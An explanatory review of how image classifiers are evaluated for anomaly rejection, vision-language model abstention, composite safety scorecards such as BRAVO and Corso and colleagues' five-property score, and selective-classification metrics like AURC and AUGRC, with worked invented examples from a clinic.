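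A classifier can be unsure which label fits an image or whether the image belongs to the task at all. A photograph of a desk may contain a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, all ImageNet classes, so the classifier is right to be unsure which label to give, even though the photograph plainly belongs to the task. When Li and colleagues tested how well confidence-based scores separated images with several valid labels from anomalies, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Classifiers also often give anomalies high confidence. Across 14 ImageNet models and three sets of anomalies, the highest softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, so it accepted about two-thirds of the anomalies.

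One natural reply is to stop relying on a classifier and model the familiar images directly, then reject any image with a low probability p(x). Li and colleagues answer that the useful quantity is different. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is an anomaly depends on this ratio:

p(x | anomaly) / p(x | familiar)

Suppose familiar images score around 0 on some measurement and anomalies around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar images would assign 2 and −2 the same low probability, even though 2 is about seven times as probable for an anomaly as for a familiar image and −2 is about 400 times less probable for an anomaly.

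This is a strong argument, but it also weakens the proposed alternative, because nobody can calculate the ratio without assuming something about the anomalies. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to define what counts as an anomaly. If a developer has no basis for such an assumption, an imperfect score based on familiar images may be the best option.

Another reply is that larger models learn more than their labels require. On a difficult set of near anomalies, the FPR95 of the highest softmax probability was 77% for a ResNet-50 and 56% for a much larger network pretrained on a vast image collection. The larger network did better but still accepted more than half of the anomalies. Some of the gains in such comparisons may also come from exposure to similar images during pretraining. Li and colleagues found that detection jumped suddenly among models whose pretraining data included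 the collection from which the anomalies came.

Li and colleagues also tested adding an "other" class. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". The network then rejected bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice, which were closer to the known classes. They conclude that the method works only if the training anomalies resemble the later ones, which is often unrealistic. The dermatology study partly met this condition, because its unseen diseases were still skin diseases, photographed in the same clinics. Its gain from 0.721 to 0.794 is consistent with this conclusion, and suggests that the method is most useful where the likely anomalies are related to one another. Training a network to be uncertain about images from outside the known classes can also reduce its accuracy on shifted images of those classes.

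Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar images and anomalies, and called its remaining errors irreducible for any feature-based method. The experiment is good evidence that the problem is hard, but it does not show that the errors are irreducible, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary. A more flexible detector might separate the same features, and one that used earlier layers would have additional information.

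The most practical argument for existing detectors is that users mainly need to avoid wrong labels. Jaeger and colleagues treat anomalies and ordinary mistakes as parts of one task, so a detector that rejects an ambiguous photograph of a desk has not necessarily failed. This argument holds when low confidence accompanies real errors, but it does not cover confident errors such as the robotic instruments that the surgical classifier called graspers with 94% confidence.

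### Asking a model to abstain

Vision-language models that follow written instructions allow a more direct approach, because a user can ask whether an image fits any of the categories. *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* (Wang and Nalisnick, 2026) tests whether such models abstain when they should. The prompt defines the task, so an anomaly is any image outside the categories the user lists, even if the model saw thousands of similar images in training.

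*Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025), an earlier version of the study, tested models by asking them to sort ImageNet photographs with added noise into CIFAR-10's ten categories. Some smaller and older models labelled a very noisy picture of a cat as a dog, a person or a car. When the prompt included an instruction to answer "unknown" if the image was too ambiguous to classify with confidence, these models did so. Larger and newer models often declined to classify even without the instruction.

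In a larger test with 1,000 images, models without explicit permission to abstain became less accurate as the noise increased. With permission, they rejected more images as the noise increased, and their accuracy on the rest was much higher. Accuracy on the answered images must be read with the rejection rate, since a model could score well by answering only the easiest few. The instruction also worked for separating CIFAR-10's categories from other images. Wang and Nalisnick report near-perfect results in several settings with natural photographs.

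The models seem to fail to reject invalid images partly because they follow the prompt's instructions. In one example, a small model received a drawing of random lines and was asked whether the heart tracing was normal or abnormal. It answered "normal" and described heartbeats that were not there. When the prompt allowed it to reject images that were not heart tracings, the same model replied that the drawing did not look like one.

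When models classified galaxies by shape, permission to abstain was not enough, because they did not reliably recognise which images were uncertain. Wang and Nalisnick attribute this to a lack of specialised knowledge. The prompt contains the question that Li and colleagues say detectors should answer, but a model cannot answer it well without knowing what makes a galaxy's shape ambiguous. The tests used models such as GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, which newer ones have since overtaken, so current models might do better.

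Wang and Nalisnick propose a way to check in advance, without labelled images, whether a model detects ambiguity. A user asks the model to describe the same image several times, with some randomness in its wording, and compares the descriptions. The descriptions agreed for a clear photograph and varied widely for a noisy version of it, which suggests that the model detected the ambiguity. They hardly varied for a galaxy whose spiral arms human annotators disagreed about. A hospital could try the same check on scans that its specialists find ambiguous before trusting a model to abstain.

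## Scorecards and composite scores

Each test described so far measures one property, and researchers often run the tests on different classifiers. A clinic needs to know how a single classifier does on all of them. The most direct approach is to run one fixed model through every test and report the results side by side as a scorecard, as the PixMix paper does with its five safety measures. Some researchers then combine the results into a single number, called a composite score, as Hesse and colleagues do with QUBA. This makes models easy to rank, but someone has to decide how much each property counts.

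### A row of results for one system

In *Plex*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue that testing tasks separately has fragmented the field, and that methods for detecting images of new classes have often made models worse at other tasks. They tested large pretrained models on 10 types of task, using 40 datasets of images and text. Each model had to do well on all the tasks as it stood, without a score designed or tuned for any one of them.

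A row of results that breaks this rule can describe a system that nobody could install. Suppose a supplier trains one network to cope with new cameras and another to detect anomalies, then reports the better figure from each. Both figures are true, but a clinic that installs either network gets only one of them. Four things must stay fixed for the row to describe one deployable system:

| What stays fixed | What can go wrong if it changes between tests |
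|---|---|
| Weights, the settings a network learns in training | Further training can improve one property and harm another |
| Preprocessing, such as cropping and resizing | The same photograph can get a different label and confidence |
| Thresholds and confidence corrections | A threshold chosen for each set of anomalies makes a detector look better than it will be in use |
| Data used for tuning | Settings chosen on examples of the test anomalies will not suit unexpected ones |

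The system may still treat images differently, for example by setting a separate temperature for each one, as long as the rule for doing so was fixed in advance.

Even light retraining can change a model's row on the scorecard. *CRS-Bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 pretrained networks on skin, eye and chest images, first by training only a simple classifier on top of each network, then by adapting the networks themselves with a small set of additional trained weights. The three networks with the best overall scores stayed at the top, but BiomedCLIP fell from 4th place to 13th and LLaVA-Med rose from 11th to 4th. A hospital that adapts a model to its own scans therefore needs to repeat the tests afterwards.

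Standard confidence corrections such as temperature scaling reduced the ECE by 54% to 77% in six tests by Lin and colleagues. A buyer who plans to apply such a correction but compares uncorrected models may reject one for a fault that is easy to repair.

### Five properties drawn from government guidance

Corso and colleagues give the fullest example of a scorecard with a total score. They started from policy documents that included a US Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons, the European Commission's 2021 proposal for regulating AI, and OECD guidance. These documents call for accurate outputs that hold up in new situations, which the researchers measure as accuracy on familiar images and robustness to distribution shift. The documents also call for security, from which the researchers derive resistance to deliberate attack, and for systems that "fail gracefully", which they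 take to require calibration and anomaly detection.

They scored models on the three WILDS tasks introduced earlier: naming 182 animal species in camera-trap photographs, assigning satellite images to 62 kinds of land use, and finding tumour tissue. Each task had two real shifts, such as two hospitals absent from the training data, and one set of mildly corrupted images. With p_0 as the accuracy on familiar images and p_1, p_2 and p_3 as the accuracies on the shifted sets, the scores are:

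shift robustness = (p_1/p_0 + p_2/p_0 + p_3/p_0) / 3

attack robustness = accuracy under attack / p_0

calibration = 1 − (mean ECE / 0.5)

anomaly detection = mean AUROC of four detectors

total = Σ (weight × score), over all five properties

The mean ECE covers the familiar set and all three shifted sets. The divisor of 0.5 is the ECE of a two-class model that is right half the time but always fully confident. The four detectors use the highest softmax probability, the highest logit, the energy score and ODIN. Corso and colleagues say that the weights should depend on the application, but they gave every property a weight of 0.2. An invented camera-trap classifier shows how the calculation works:

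| Property | Measurements | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar accuracy | 75% | 0.75 |
| Shift robustness | Accuracies of 66%, 63% and 72% | 0.89 |
| Attack robustness | 15% accuracy under attack | 0.20 |
| Calibration | ECEs of 0.04, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.06 | 0.86 |
| Anomaly detection | AUROCs of 0.82, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Total | | 0.71 |

Even with equal weights, the properties differ in importance because their scales differ. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5 for anomaly detection. A tissue classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to chance, 50%, still scores 0.53 on that shift. The calibration score can fall below zero. It would be −0.38 for the average ECE of 0.69 that Lehmann and colleagues measured under sensor noise.

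On the tissue task, every model scored above 70% on familiar accuracy, so the researchers also rescaled that measure to count 70% as 0 and 100% as 1. An improvement from 94% to 97% therefore adds 0.10 to the accuracy score, compared with 0.03 on the other tasks.

### Results from more than 500 models

Corso and colleagues combined 234 published models with 287 they trained themselves. They grouped the models by technique and subtracted each group's average from its members' scores, so that differences between techniques would not create correlations. For each pair of properties, they then calculated R², the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. Most values were below 0.2. The table shows the main exceptions among the properties discussed here.

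| Pair of properties | Camera traps | Satellite images | Tumour tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift robustness and calibration | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| The same pair, fine-tuned models only | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Familiar accuracy and calibration | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Familiar accuracy and anomaly detection | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

The researchers conclude that the properties are largely independent. They argue that this is because many different networks fit the same training data equally well, and training does not determine how those networks behave in other respects. A developer who selects a model by accuracy alone therefore leaves its other properties largely to chance.

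Shift robustness and calibration are linked partly because both scores use the same shifted images. If accuracy falls on those images while confidence stays high, both scores fall. Measurement error may also have hidden some relations between scores. For example, the researchers tested attack robustness on only 128 images, and random error in a score makes its correlations look weaker.

Some techniques could also improve several properties at once even if those properties are nearly independent within groups, because subtracting the group averages removes the techniques' effect. To measure that effect, the researchers compared the best total in each group with the best total among ordinarily trained models. Ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models, raised the total by 0.12 on average. Data augmentation and fine-tuning of large pretrained models each raised it by about 0.08.

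The gain from ensembles probably overstates the value of combining models. For each result, the researchers built 50 random combinations and kept the one that did best on validation images. They also fitted the combination's weights, which for a single model amounts to temperature scaling. On the tissue task, most of the benefit came from choosing the best model, and ensembles of five did worse than smaller ones. Comparing only the best model in each group also favours groups with more models.

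Fine-tuning improved shift robustness, calibration and anomaly detection on all three tasks, but it greatly reduced attack robustness on the tissue task, so the total for that task rose only slightly. A hospital that does not expect tampering with its slides could give attack robustness less weight, and would then find fine-tuning more valuable than the published total implies.

Other techniques had narrower effects. Training on attacked images was the only technique that consistently improved attack robustness, but it reduced familiar accuracy on camera-trap images. Training methods designed for shifts between known groups of images did not consistently improve shift robustness. Temperature scaling usually improved calibration and left the other scores almost unchanged.

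### Easy anomalies and disagreeing detectors

The anomaly score is the weakest part of the design. For the camera-trap classifier, the anomalies were all far anomalies: tissue slides, satellite images, microscope images of cells, and random noise. A wildlife researcher would be more concerned about the same cameras photographing an animal missing from the list of 182 species, and the score does not cover that case. Corso and colleagues acknowledge that their anomalies may not resemble the ones a user needs to detect.

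They also pooled all the anomalies into one set before calculating the AUROC, so a large collection of easy images can outweigh a small collection of hard ones. For example, if a detector has an AUROC of 1 on 9,000 noise images and 0.60 on 1,000 photographs of unlisted animals, its pooled AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.96.

*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) uses a better procedure for a related task, telling generated images from real photographs. It compares each generator's images separately with each of five collections of real photographs, then averages the five results with equal weight. Equal averaging would give 0.80 in the invented pool, but a reader would still need the separate figures to see that unlisted animals are the problem.

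The score also depends on the choice of detector. Across models from all three tasks, the R² between the AUROCs of the energy score and the highest logit was 0.96, but between those of the energy score and ODIN it was only 0.18. The close agreement is expected because the largest logit dominates the energy formula. Averaging the four detectors therefore counts nearly the same method twice.

Corso and colleagues average results across detectors because they expect a network that does well with several of them to have learned features suited to detection in general. That is a reasonable way to compare networks, but a deployed system would normally use one detector. The invented camera-trap classifier has an average AUROC of 0.83, but its users would get 0.91 with the energy score or 0.69 with ODIN. All four detectors also rely on logits or softmax probabilities. None measures distances between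 features, which worked much better on the brain scans Gutbrod and colleagues tested.

### Two models with the same average

Averaging can hide a serious weakness even when every score is sound. Consider two invented models, one with uneven scores and one with even scores:

| | Uneven model | Even model |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Calibration | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Anomaly rejection | 0.55 | 0.80 |
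| Arithmetic mean | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Lowest score | 0.55 | 0.80 |

If the anomaly score is an AUROC, the uneven model ranks anomalies barely better than chance, but its high scores on the other two properties fully offset this weakness in the arithmetic mean. A clinic that rarely sees diseases outside the model's label set might accept the weakness, but it could not detect it from the mean alone.

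The harmonic mean of n scores is n divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

harmonic mean = n / (1/s_1 + 1/s_2 + … + 1/s_n)

Low scores have large reciprocals, so they lower the harmonic mean more than high scores raise it. For the uneven model, a small improvement in anomaly rejection would raise it about three times as much as the same improvement in generalisation.

*Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy* (2025) combines accuracy, calibration and the quality of uncertainty estimates in a harmonic mean, so that a model cannot score highly while doing badly on any one of them. It weights all three equally to "avoid any assumptions about application priorities", but equal weighting is itself an assumption about priorities and may be wrong for a particular use.

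Both means also depend on where each scale starts. If we keep the same models and weights but rescale the AUROC so that chance counts as 0 instead of 0.5, the anomaly scores become 0.10 for the uneven model and 0.60 for the even one. The arithmetic means, previously tied, become 0.65 and 0.73, and the harmonic means become 0.25 and 0.72.

### The BRAVO index

The BRAVO challenge used the harmonic mean to score software for self-driving cars (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024, *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*). Models labelled every pixel of a street scene as one of 19 classes, such as road or person. The test images included real scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness; real scenes with unusual objects on the road; and photographs with artificial raindrops, light flares, inserted objects or altered backgrounds.

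The index combines two scores, both written as percentages:

- The semantic score is the harmonic mean of six measures on pixels of known classes. One is the overlap between predicted and true regions, which measures accuracy. The others are one minus the ECE and four measures of how well confidence separates correct pixels from wrong ones.
- The unknown-object score is the harmonic mean of three measures of how well low confidence identifies pixels that belong to unknown objects.

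BRAVO index = 2 × semantic × unknown / (semantic + unknown)

Entrants had to submit one label and one confidence value for each pixel. The organisers used the same confidence values for both scores, so the results describe a single system. The anomalies are also more relevant than random noise because they appear in the kind of scene the system is meant to interpret.

Four of the systems show the effect of the harmonic mean. DINOv2 is a pretrained network that comes in several sizes, and a decoder turns its features into pixel labels.

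| System | Semantic | Unknown objects | Arithmetic mean | BRAVO index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large DINOv2, simple decoder (winner) | 69.8 | 88.1 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
| Small DINOv2, simple decoder | 69.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.9 |
| Giant DINOv2, Mask2Former decoder | 49.7 | 92.1 | 70.9 | 64.5 |
| HMSA, an older segmentation model | 70.6 | 24.2 | 47.4 | 36.0 |

The giant model beats the small one on the arithmetic mean but loses on the index. It labelled known classes best among these systems, with regions that overlapped the true ones by 78.2%, compared with 66.5% for the small model. Its semantic score is low because five of the six semantic measures concern confidence, and its confidence was a poor guide to which of its pixels were wrong. That weakness matters a great deal if a car slows down whenever confidence is low. If the car uses only the labels and a separate alarm for unknown objects,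 the giant model may be the better choice.

One of the six measures, which assesses how well low confidence identifies wrong pixels, can also penalise accuracy because it tends to be lower when errors are rare. A network with 44.9% overlap scored 54.7 on this measure, while the winner, with 76.7% overlap, scored 40.0. The winning team suggested that this might be because accurate models make fewer errors. The measure has a large effect on the semantic score because the harmonic mean gives low numbers more weight.

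A harmonic mean does not rule out severe failures either. Among models trained on a single set of street scenes, the third-placed team's system had an ECE of 52.7%, so its confidence was almost useless as a probability. Its index was still 61.1, only 0.1 below the runner-up's.

The semantic and unknown-object scores had a correlation of −0.05 across the submissions. This fits the weak relations Corso and colleagues found, although they used a different task and different measures. The organisers kept the benchmark for a second edition and added a track for models trained only on synthetic images, according to the host workshop's page, UNCV's *BRAVO Challenge* (2025).

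### Minimum requirements, missing results and no total

A buyer who will not accept a serious weakness in any property can set a minimum score for each one. With a minimum of 0.75, the even model passes and the uneven model fails, however high its other scores are. A limit on ECE would also have excluded the third-placed BRAVO system.

Choosing the minimum is difficult. Corso and colleagues set none because acceptable failure rates vary so much. They note that aviation can require fewer than one failure in a billion hours, whereas medicine accepts far more when the alternatives are also risky. With a strict cut-off, whether a classifier passes can also depend on chance, since scores of 0.74 and 0.76 from a small test may not reflect a real difference. Requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to meet the minimum would reduce this risk but take more test images.

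Any rule also has to handle missing results. *BRUCE* (2026), a benchmark that tests vision-language models on corrupted scientific images, leaves calibration out of the average when a model provides no confidence. The stated reason is that the missing result should neither help nor harm the model, but omission helps any model that would have scored lower on calibration than its average on the other measures. If a model scores 0.80 on three measures and would have scored 0.40 on calibration, omission raises its average from 0.70 to 0.80.

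Missing results can distort rankings in the other direction. Lin and colleagues report that CheXzero, a chest X-ray model, ranked 11th by AUROC but 5th on their composite score. CheXzero had no result for the eye images, so its average covers only the skin and chest tasks. Every model had its lowest AUROC on the chest images, which count for half of CheXzero's average but only a third of most other models' averages. On the skin and chest tasks alone, CheXzero would rank 6th by AUROC, based on Lin and colleagues' figures. Most of its apparent rise therefore comes from comparing averages over different tasks.

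Their composite tries to combine several rules. It measures ability to separate classes, calibration, robustness and how well performance holds up with fewer training labels, but it omits anomaly rejection. After rescaling each score to run from 0 to 1, it adds three parts:

composite = 0.60 × dominance + 0.25 × closeness to perfect scores + 0.15 × lowest score

A model's dominance is the share of a fixed group of reference models that it equals or beats on every property and clearly beats on at least one. Because the group is fixed, a model's published score doesn't change when someone tests another model. When the researchers instead rescaled the scores for each new group, existing scores changed by 0.053 on average and by as much as 0.167.

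The same three models ranked highest in all 1,000 trials with different weights, but their order was less certain. PanDerm scored 0.703 and MedSigLIP 0.701, and when the researchers resampled the training runs, PanDerm came first 66% of the time. The ranking also transferred poorly across datasets. When the researchers left out each of the three main datasets in turn and ranked the models on the others, the top model was never the best on the omitted dataset.

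Lin and colleagues recommend publishing the separate results alongside any total. A buyer can then discard any model that another equals or beats on every property, without choosing weights. This doesn't settle the choice between the uneven model, which is better on two properties, and the even model, which is better on the third. The buyer still has to decide whether those two properties matter more than the third.

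Even a complete scorecard row doesn't show how the properties combine on individual images. Suppose two systems have identical accuracy, calibration and anomaly scores, and each wrongly rejects 50 familiar images. If the first rejects only images it would have mislabelled and the second only images it would have labelled correctly, the first accepts 50 fewer mislabelled images. To detect this difference, researchers have to score the decision to accept or reject each image. They can do this with AURC, which averages the error rate among accepted images as the system accepts more of them.

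## Scoring the decision to accept or reject an image

A scorecard reports separate figures for generalisation, calibration and anomaly rejection. Researchers can also treat the classifier and its rejection rule as one system and count the wrong answers that the rule accepts. This count includes errors from any cause, such as a blurred photograph, an unfamiliar camera or a disease that isn't among the classifier's labels. The approach, now called selective classification, goes back at least to Chow's work on character recognition in 1957.

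In the invented clinic, the classifier gave wrong labels to 120 of 1,000 images. Suppose the clinic adds a rule that withholds the label when a confidence score falls below a cut-off, and sends the image to a doctor instead. One possible result is:

| Classifier's label | Images | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 880 | 60 | 820 |
| Wrong, familiar image | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong, new camera | 30 | 15 | 15 |
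| Wrong, unlisted condition | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| All images | 1,000 | 135 | 865 |

The system accepts 865 images and gets 45 of them wrong. Its selective risk, the share of accepted images with a wrong answer, is 5.2%, compared with 12% without the rejection rule. A doctor has to read the 135 rejected images, including 60 that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

Coverage is the share of images that the system answers. It is 86.5% for all 1,000 images, but 90% for the 950 that show listed conditions, since the system accepts 855 of those. The figure for all images shows how much work is left for the doctor. However, it falls whenever the rule correctly rejects an unlisted condition, so the figure for listed conditions is a better guide to how much useful work the classifier still does. Papers use both versions, and their results are comparable only if they use the same one.

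### Building the risk-coverage curve

A stricter cut-off would lower both the coverage and, if the confidence score is any good, the risk. The risk-coverage curve shows this trade-off for every possible cut-off. Building it takes four steps:

1. Run the classifier on labelled test images and mark each answer right or wrong. Any label for an anomaly is wrong.
2. Sort the images from most to least confident.
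3. Accept only the most confident image and calculate the selective risk. Then accept the top two, the top three and so on, until the system accepts everything.
4. Plot the selective risk against the coverage.

For five images, the calculation might look like this:

| Images accepted | Latest answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 20% | 0/1 = 0 |
| 2 | Right | 40% | 0/2 = 0 |
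| 3 | Wrong | 60% | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| 4 | Right | 80% | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 5 | Wrong | 100% | 2/5 = 0.40 |

AURC, the area under this curve, is the average of the selective risks. With N images:

AURC = (1/N) Σ_k (errors among the k most confident images / k)

Here AURC is 0.98/5, or about 0.20. If the same two errors had come last in the order, it would have been 0.13, so a better ranking lowers AURC. If the classifier had also labelled one of those two images correctly, leaving a single error in last place, AURC would have been 0.04, so better accuracy lowers it too.

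Accuracy also limits how low AURC can go. On a large test set where the classifier is right on a share p of the images, a perfect ranking gives:

lowest AURC = (1 − p) + p ln p

A random ranking gives an AURC of 1 − p, where p is the overall accuracy. At the clinic's accuracy of 88%, AURC is 0.0075 for a perfect ranking and 0.12 for a random one. At 95% accuracy, it would be 0.0013 and 0.05, respectively.

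AURC depends only on the order of the scores, so calibration has no direct effect on it. For the 100 invented predictions from the section on calibration, AURC is 0.13 with both the original and the corrected confidences. With the constant confidence of 0.77, it rises to 0.23, the classifier's overall error rate, even though the ECE is zero. Temperature scaling can change AURC when there are three or more classes, but only by reordering the images.

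Jaeger and colleagues found that two public programs for calculating AURC mishandled tied scores. One put tied images in an arbitrary order, which added noise. The other let the risk drop to zero at the low-coverage end of the curve, which made methods that gave many images the same top score look better than they were.

Rounding can also create ties. A very confident network produces many probabilities so close to 1 that a computer stores them as exactly 1. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues measured an AURC of 0.0035 at the usual 32-bit precision and 0.00095 at 64-bit precision. The classifier and labels were the same, but rounding at 32 bits had erased much of the ranking. If a new score outperforms softmax at standard precision, the difference may therefore come from rounding.

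### FD-Shifts: one test for rival methods

AURC measures both error prevention, through accuracy, and error detection, through ranking. Jaeger and colleagues described these as two parts of one task and made AURC the main measure in FD-Shifts, a benchmark that compares methods from several fields. They designed the benchmark in response to three problems with earlier evaluations.

One problem was that some fields used measures that ignored the classifier's accuracy. Researchers who study misclassification often report the AUROC for ranking right answers above wrong ones. But many confidence methods change how the network trains, and therefore which errors it makes. A method that damages the classifier may add errors that are easy to spot, which raises its AUROC. ConfidNet, which trains an additional network to estimate the probability of the correct class, had a better AUROC on CIFAR-10 and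 CIFAR-100 than Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and averages the softmax probabilities. But Monte Carlo dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and it had the lower, and therefore better, AURC on both datasets (0.067 against 0.073 on CIFAR-100).

Researchers also tested each method on only a few causes of failure. Studies of misclassification mostly used images like the training data, while studies of anomaly detection used only images of new classes. Few tested confidence scores on images of known classes from a new source, such as a different hospital or camera, although researchers who study accuracy had built many datasets of such images.

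The third criticism is that anomaly detection researchers usually say they want to prevent wrong outputs, but they test whether a detector separates familiar images from foreign ones. A detector therefore gets credit for accepting a familiar image even if the classifier mislabels it. Rejecting that image counts as a false alarm, even though doing so would have kept a wrong label out of a patient's file.

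FD-Shifts trains classifiers on six datasets: camera-trap photographs, tumour tissue, house numbers, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and BREEDS, a set of everyday photographs. The shifted images include new camera locations, a new hospital, unfamiliar varieties of known classes, 15 types of corruption, and near and far anomalies. Jaeger and colleagues compared softmax probabilities, entropy (a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread), the highest logit, Mahalanobis distance and several methods that learn a confidence score during training. The team used small convolutional networks, which are an older design, and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, and repeated most experiments five times.

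The plain softmax score was the best overall. No other method beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of tests, and methods that learned a confidence score often struggled to do so even on the kind of data they were designed for. These are some of the transformer's results, in thousandths of AURC:

| Test images | Highest softmax probability | Same, averaged over 50 dropout runs | Mahalanobis distance |
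|---|---|---|---|
| BREEDS, familiar | 1.9 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| BREEDS, new varieties of known classes | 105 | 108 | 159 |
| Camera traps, new locations | 71 | 145 | 170 |
| Tumour tissue, new hospital | 62.5 | 304 | 95 |
| Camera traps, with unlisted animals | 267 | 163 | 360 |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as anomalies | 238 | 240 | 219 |
| House numbers, with CIFAR-10 as anomalies | 53 | 52 | 49 |

Mahalanobis distance did better on the last two tests, which contain anomalies, but much worse on shifted images of known classes. This is a serious disadvantage if a clinic expects both kinds of image. The conclusion about softmax also covers two methods, since Jaeger and colleagues counted the dropout version as a softmax baseline. Dropout greatly reduced AURC with unlisted animals but raised it almost fivefold at the new hospital. A developer can't tell from the overall finding which of the two to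 use.

Softmax did not always outperform methods that learn a confidence score. With the convolutional network, ConfidNet had a slightly lower AURC than softmax at the new hospital (0.132 against 0.143). Results on the tissue images varied so much between training runs that Jaeger and colleagues repeated the runs ten times.

AURC values from different tests are hard to compare because the mix of images affects them. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as anomalies, the transformer's softmax score was close to ideal despite its high AURC of 0.404. About three-quarters of the images in that test were anomalies, so by the formula above, even a perfect ranking would have had an AURC of about 0.397. This calculation requires leaving out the familiar images that the classifier mislabelled, as Jaeger and colleagues did in their new-class tests to keep the focus on anomalies.

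The transformer had a lower AURC than the convolutional networks on every dataset except the camera traps. Its advantage came from making fewer errors, since the two designs were about equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. AURC alone does not separate error rate from ranking quality, so accuracy and AUROC are worth reporting too.

A much smaller experiment supports using simple scores on familiar images. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 and compared ways of detecting its errors. The softmax probability and entropy both had an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.822 for the distance from the predicted class's average features. Combining all three lowered the AUROC to 0.881. The experiment used one training run and no shifted images, and its distance score was simpler than the Mahalanobis version, so it is weak evidence about distance-based scores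 in general.

### The flaw in AURC

Several of the researchers behind FD-Shifts later concluded in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) that AURC gives too much weight to confident errors because it averages selective risk over all cut-offs. Selective risk divides by the number of accepted images, so an error near the top of the ranking produces a very high risk when the system accepts only a few images.

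Traub and colleagues propose generalised risk, which divides by all the images instead:

generalised risk = wrong answers accepted / all images

In the clinic, this is 45/1,000, or 4.5%. Selective risk is the chance that an accepted answer is wrong, which is what a patient who receives that answer needs to know. Generalised risk is the chance that a new image, not yet accepted or rejected, will lead to an undetected wrong answer.

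AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalised risk against coverage. It runs from 0 to 0.5, with lower values better. The two areas treat a single error among 1,000 images very differently:

| Error's place in the ranking | Added to AURC, in thousandths | Added to AUGRC, in thousandths |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| 100th | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 500th | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 900th | 0.1 | 0.1 |

An error in first place adds about eleven times as much to AURC as one in the middle of the ranking, but only twice as much to AUGRC, so the two metrics can disagree about which confidence score is better. Suppose two scores rank the same 1,000 answers, three of which are wrong. Score A puts the errors in places 1, 950 and 1,000, and score B puts them in places 600, 640 and 700. A's AURC is 0.0075, nearly six times B's 0.0013. But a clinic that accepts the top 900 answers accepts one error with A and all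 three with B. A gives fewer errors at any coverage from 64% up to just below 100%, and its AUGRC is slightly lower.

Confident errors may be the most dangerous, since people are least likely to check them. That is a good reason to give them more weight, but it doesn't justify the particular weights in AURC, which heavily emphasise performance when the system accepts only a few images, even though hardly anyone would install a classifier that sends almost every case to a doctor.

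A system that rejects every image has a generalised risk of zero, so the clinic's 4.5% needs to be read alongside its coverage. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) sensibly reports both AURC and AUGRC, and does not count images passed to a radiologist as correctly classified.

*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) gives a formula that shows exactly what enters AUGRC. If p is the classifier's accuracy and AUROC measures how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, then:

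AUGRC = p(1 − p)(1 − AUROC) + ½(1 − p)²

AUGRC depends only on accuracy, p, and ranking. The ½(1 − p)² term remains even with a perfect ranking, because a system that accepts every image also accepts the classifier's errors. If two confidence scores use the same classifier, p is the same for both, so AUGRC ranks them in the same order as AUROC and adds nothing new.

To apply the formula to the clinic, we need the whole ranking, but the example gives only one cut-off. If we assume that the order is random among the accepted images and random among the rejected ones, the AUROC is 0.78 and the areas are:

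| Ranking of the clinic's 1,000 answers | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.120 | 0.060 |
| The clinic's rule | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Perfect | 0.0075 | 0.0072 |

An AUGRC of 0.031 means that, averaged over all levels of coverage, about 31 of every 1,000 images would lead to an undetected wrong answer.

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets and found that switching from AURC to AUGRC substantially changed the rankings on five of them. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) notes that even two ways of adding up the area under the same curve can rank different classifiers first when their scores are close.

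Neither area shows how a system will perform at the cut-off a clinic uses. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a case in which a method does well at coverages of 50% to 70%, and so has a good area score, but falls behind at 80%. A developer who knows the required coverage should compare the methods' risks at that coverage.

### Separate thresholds for anomalies and likely errors

The methods so far use a single score to detect both anomalies and ordinary mistakes. The FD-Shifts results suggest that this is difficult, since Mahalanobis distance was better on some anomalies and softmax was better on most other failures. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two scores, each with its own threshold. The system accepts an image only if the anomaly score indicates that the image belongs to the task and the confidence score indicates that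 the label is probably right.

They measure the result with an extended version of F1, a standard measure that combines precision and recall:

precision = right answers accepted / all images accepted

recall = right answers accepted / all images within the task

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Double-scoring F1 (DS-F1) is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves on the test images. DS-AURC extends AURC to pairs of thresholds. Many pairs can give the same coverage, so DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest selective risk at each level of coverage and calculates the area under the resulting curve. Accepted anomalies count as errors, but coverage includes only images within the task.

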